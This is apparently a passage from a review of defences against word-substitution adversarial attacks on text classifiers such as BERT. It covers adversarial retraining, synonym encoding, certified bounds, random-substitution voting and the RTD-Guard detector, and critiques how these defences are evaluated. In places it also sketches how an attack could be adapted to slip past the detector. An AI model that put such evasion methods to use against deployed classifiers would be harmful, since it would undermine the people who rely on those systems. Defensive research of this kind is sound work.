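The most obvious defence is to add altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. When Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler's outputs for MR, BERT's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. If its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 86.0%, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to about 78%. The classifier learned from one set of altered texts, but the attack runs a new search against the retrained classifier and finds others that fool it.

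Hauser and colleagues tried the same approach on a much larger scale. TextFooler's success rate on AG's News fell from 84.99% to 56.20% after they added 103,026 altered news items to the training data, but its success rate on Yelp rose from 90.47% to 95.12% after they added 179,335 altered reviews. They suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that training on altered versions helps little. Generating new adversarial texts throughout training worked better, reducing the success rate to 34.54% on AG's News and 59.52% on Yelp, but it took 160 hours on AG's News, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training.

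*destroR* retrained its Bangla classifiers on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on outputs from all its attack families. Training on outputs from all the families worked best against every attack, but only by a small margin. BAE still succeeded on 51.7% of texts, compared with 56.2% after training on paraphrases alone. The study has no results for the same classifiers before retraining, so it can't show how much robustness retraining added.

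### Making a word swap matter less

Synonym encoding sorts the vocabulary into clusters of synonyms and gives every word in a cluster the same code. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them leaves the classifier's input unchanged, so the label can't change. But the encoding also loses detail, so a classifier that receives the same code for "decent" and "great" can't distinguish faint praise from strong praise.

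Interval bound propagation can certify that no combination of listed synonyms will change a prediction. For each word, it draws a box around the vectors of that word and all its listed synonyms. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest scores that any vectors in those boxes could produce. The prediction is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond to any word, so the method can fail to certify predictions that no listed synonyms would change.

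Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how strongly the output can react to any change in the input. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each input number j and output number i, an upper limit on how fast output i can change as input j changes. If a word swap moves the input by δ, then

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

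Suppose this limits the change in each of two logits to 0.4. The margin between them can then shrink by at most 0.8, so a prediction with a margin of 1.0 is safe. Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual classification error and all the entries of M, which lowers the limits.

The table gives Bouri and Saoud's results for a recurrent network on IMDB. The figures are accuracies, so higher is better.

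| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under PWWS | Under genetic attack | Under particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Synonym encoding | 86.8% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth bound matrices | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

Growth bound matrices give the highest accuracy under attack, but much of their lead over interval bounds comes from better accuracy on unaltered reviews. Of the reviews each model initially classified correctly, PWWS succeeded on about 14% with growth bound matrices and 13% with interval bounds. For a convolutional network, the figures are 15% and 7%.

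The particle swarm attack did worst here, which is odd because it draws on HowNet's long candidate lists and usually has the strongest search. Its figure of 84.3% is also the same for the convolutional network. Perhaps the search ran out of queries, or one of the two figures is a copying error.

Bouri and Saoud also describe 84.3% as "certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points better than interval bounds. These numbers match the particle swarm column, where they measure how many reviews survived one attack. A certificate has to cover every permitted combination of words, including those the attack never tried. For a recurrent network, M also limits only one processing step, so a guarantee for a whole review would have to follow the effect of each swap through all the later steps and the final layer.

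Their most striking result is for BERT on IMDB, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 90.6% with no loss on unaltered reviews. However, they derive the limits for recurrent, convolutional and state space networks, and describe BERT as the layer that supplies word vectors to these networks. The derivation does not limit how far a swap can move BERT's own output. The improvement may still be real, but it needs testing against other attacks before anyone relies on it.

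Even a valid certificate covers only the synonyms on its list. Bouri and Saoud note that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which is unrealistic. Bad entries on the list also force the classifier to ignore differences that matter. If "girl" is listed as a synonym for "kid", a certified textual entailment classifier must give the same answer for both words, even when the correct answer changes.

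### Random substitutions and voting

Hauser and colleagues designed a defence that doesn't need to run an attack. It takes replacement words from the counter-fitted vectors that also supply TextFooler's candidates. During training, it alters each batch of texts as follows:

1. Use the model's gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most, leaving out stop words.
2. For each of these words, list all words whose vectors have a cosine above 0.5 with it.
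3. Pick one of them at random, with a probability proportional to 1 minus the cosine. A word at 0.6 is therefore four times as likely as a word at 0.9, because attacks also tend to choose distant words.
4. Add the altered texts to the original batch.

The second part runs when the model classifies a text. The system makes eight copies of the text and replaces 40% of the words in each, again skipping stop words and choosing replacements at random from the same lists. It then adds up the logits across the copies and predicts the class with the highest total.

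| Classifier | AG's News, unaltered | AG's News, TextFooler success | Yelp, unaltered | Yelp, TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
| Random substitutions in training | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |
| Substitutions in training, then voting | 93.84% | 3.93% | 96.59% | 4.37% |
| Voting only | 87.89% | 10.32% | 94.50% | 6.07% |

Hauser and colleagues got the 52.37% by attacking the retrained model without voting. They then passed the successful texts to the voting system, which labelled about 92.5% of them correctly. The 3.93% is the other 7.5% of the 52.37%, so it doesn't come from an attack on the voting system itself.

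Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would normally query the complete system. They expect it to remain hard to attack because random copies make the important words harder to find, but they did not test this.

Their own comparison suggests that the voting result is too optimistic. When they masked 5% of the words at random, up to 63% of the altered news items returned to the correct label. Many of these texts evidently fool the classifier by a narrow margin, as expected when the search stops at the first label change. An attack on the voting system would instead continue until the combined prediction changed.

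Other defences that combine predictions for randomly altered copies of a text have very mixed results. Bouri and Saoud list three of them for BERT on IMDB. Under attack by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was 9.5% with SAFER, 22.0% with RanMASK and 84.4% with Text-CRS, compared with 10.3% with no defence.

### Whether unfamiliar input explains the successes

Hauser and colleagues conclude that many attacks succeed because they feed the classifier text unlike anything in its training data. Word frequencies support this for TextFooler. On AG's News, the words it removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training texts, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

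But BERT-Attack inserted fairly common words, with median frequencies of 344 on AG's News and 3,398 on Yelp, and still succeeded on most texts, so rare words can't explain its success. Its swaps do remove evidence for the correct class. On AG's News, 66% of the words it replaced were relatively more frequent in the correct topic than in any other, compared with 23% of the new words. Even a classifier that only counted words would react to such changes, and that reaction is partly justified if the new words change what the text says.

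The success of the retraining doesn't settle the matter either, because training on altered texts can correct a real weakness as well as make strange input familiar. When TextFooler had to use closer words, random substitutions also cut its success rate from 7.51% to 4.50% on AG's News and from 11.09% to 2.87% on Yelp. These tests required a word cosine of at least 0.8 and a sentence cosine of at least 0.90. The case that most successful attacks are bad input rests mainly on the human ratings of the swaps.

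The experiment also favours the defence, because the defender knows where the attacker gets its words. Hauser and colleagues always set the defence's minimum cosine similarity to match the attack's. They tested the defence against PWWS and BERT-Attack only after restricting those attacks to replacements above that minimum, so every replacement was on the defence's lists.

Even with the restriction, protection varied between datasets. Random substitutions in training reduced BERT-Attack's success from 49.53% to 16.49% on Yelp, but only from 20.72% to 18.61% on AG's News. Without the restriction, BERT-Attack could use replacements that were absent from the defended model's training, including good ones that depend on context, and the defence might fail against both kinds.

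### Detecting replaced words

*RTD-Guard* leaves the classifier as it is and tries to recognise altered texts. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose training included finding words that another model had replaced. The detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates for each word, or piece of a word, how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious ones.
3. It submits the text to the classifier with and without the masks.
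4. It flags the text if the probability of the originally predicted class changes by more than about 0.3.

In one example, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the predicted topic of a news item changed from science and technology to world affairs. Masking most of the new phrase restored the correct topic with a probability of 0.96.

With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts, *RTD-Guard* caught 97.5% of news items altered by TextFooler and 98.1% of those altered by BAE. A perplexity-based detector caught 69.5% and 23.0%, respectively. But false alarms would be a serious problem in use. If 100 out of 10,000 texts were altered, the detector would catch about 98 of them and also flag 990 unaltered texts, so only about one alarm in 11 would be correct.

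The detector also caught 96.3% to 100% of texts from the stricter version of TextFooler, so it doesn't depend on grossly broken text, although that attack still makes grammatical errors. The experiments don't include swaps that people had approved as natural.

A bigger gap is that all the altered texts came from an existing collection of attacks on BERT alone, so no attack had to get past the detector. An attack designed to do so might remove two of the detector's advantages. It could reject replacement words that ELECTRA flags as suspicious, and it could keep changing words after the label first changes, until masking a few words no longer restores the correct label.

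### What a fair test needs

Research on defences still relies heavily on old attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests only against TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, a 2018 attack that also changes individual characters. The paper justifies this choice by citing 13 other studies and noting that TextAttack offers little support for post-2021 methods. A shared set of attacks makes results easier to compare, but a defence can become good at stopping those particular attacks.

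A test that supports a general claim about robustness should meet these conditions:

- The attack queries the complete system, including any voting or detection, and its search takes the defence into account. If the system is random, the tester submits each final text several times and counts those queries too.
- The candidates come from several sources, such as WordNet, word vectors and a masked language model, and the defence has not used at least one of them.
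- The report states every threshold and query limit, and uses the same ones before and after the defence. It also gives results for a larger query limit, since a defence may only slow the search down.
- The report gives accuracy on unaltered texts and, for a detector, the rate of false alarms.
- People rate random samples of the successful texts from both the original and the defended classifier.

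Another useful test is to give the defended classifier texts that fooled an undefended model. If these texts fool it more often than a direct attack does, the defence has probably disrupted the attack's search without correcting the classifier's errors.

Automatic quality scores can't replace the ratings, especially when the attack optimises those scores. *LBA*, for example, uses sentence similarity, perplexity and a grammar checker to decide which altered texts to submit.

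Ratings matter because a defence can stop most attacks without stopping any that preserve the text's meaning. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts correctly and an attack changes the label on 800 of them, but raters find that only 40 of the altered texts keep their meaning. A defence then blocks 740 of the 760 texts that lost their meaning and none of the 40 that kept it. The reported success rate falls from 80% to 6%, but the success rate counting only texts that keep their meaning stays at 4%.

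A defence can also work better than it appears to from the reported rate. One that blocked 30 of the 40 good texts and none of the bad ones would correct three quarters of the real errors but lower the reported rate only from 80% to 77%.
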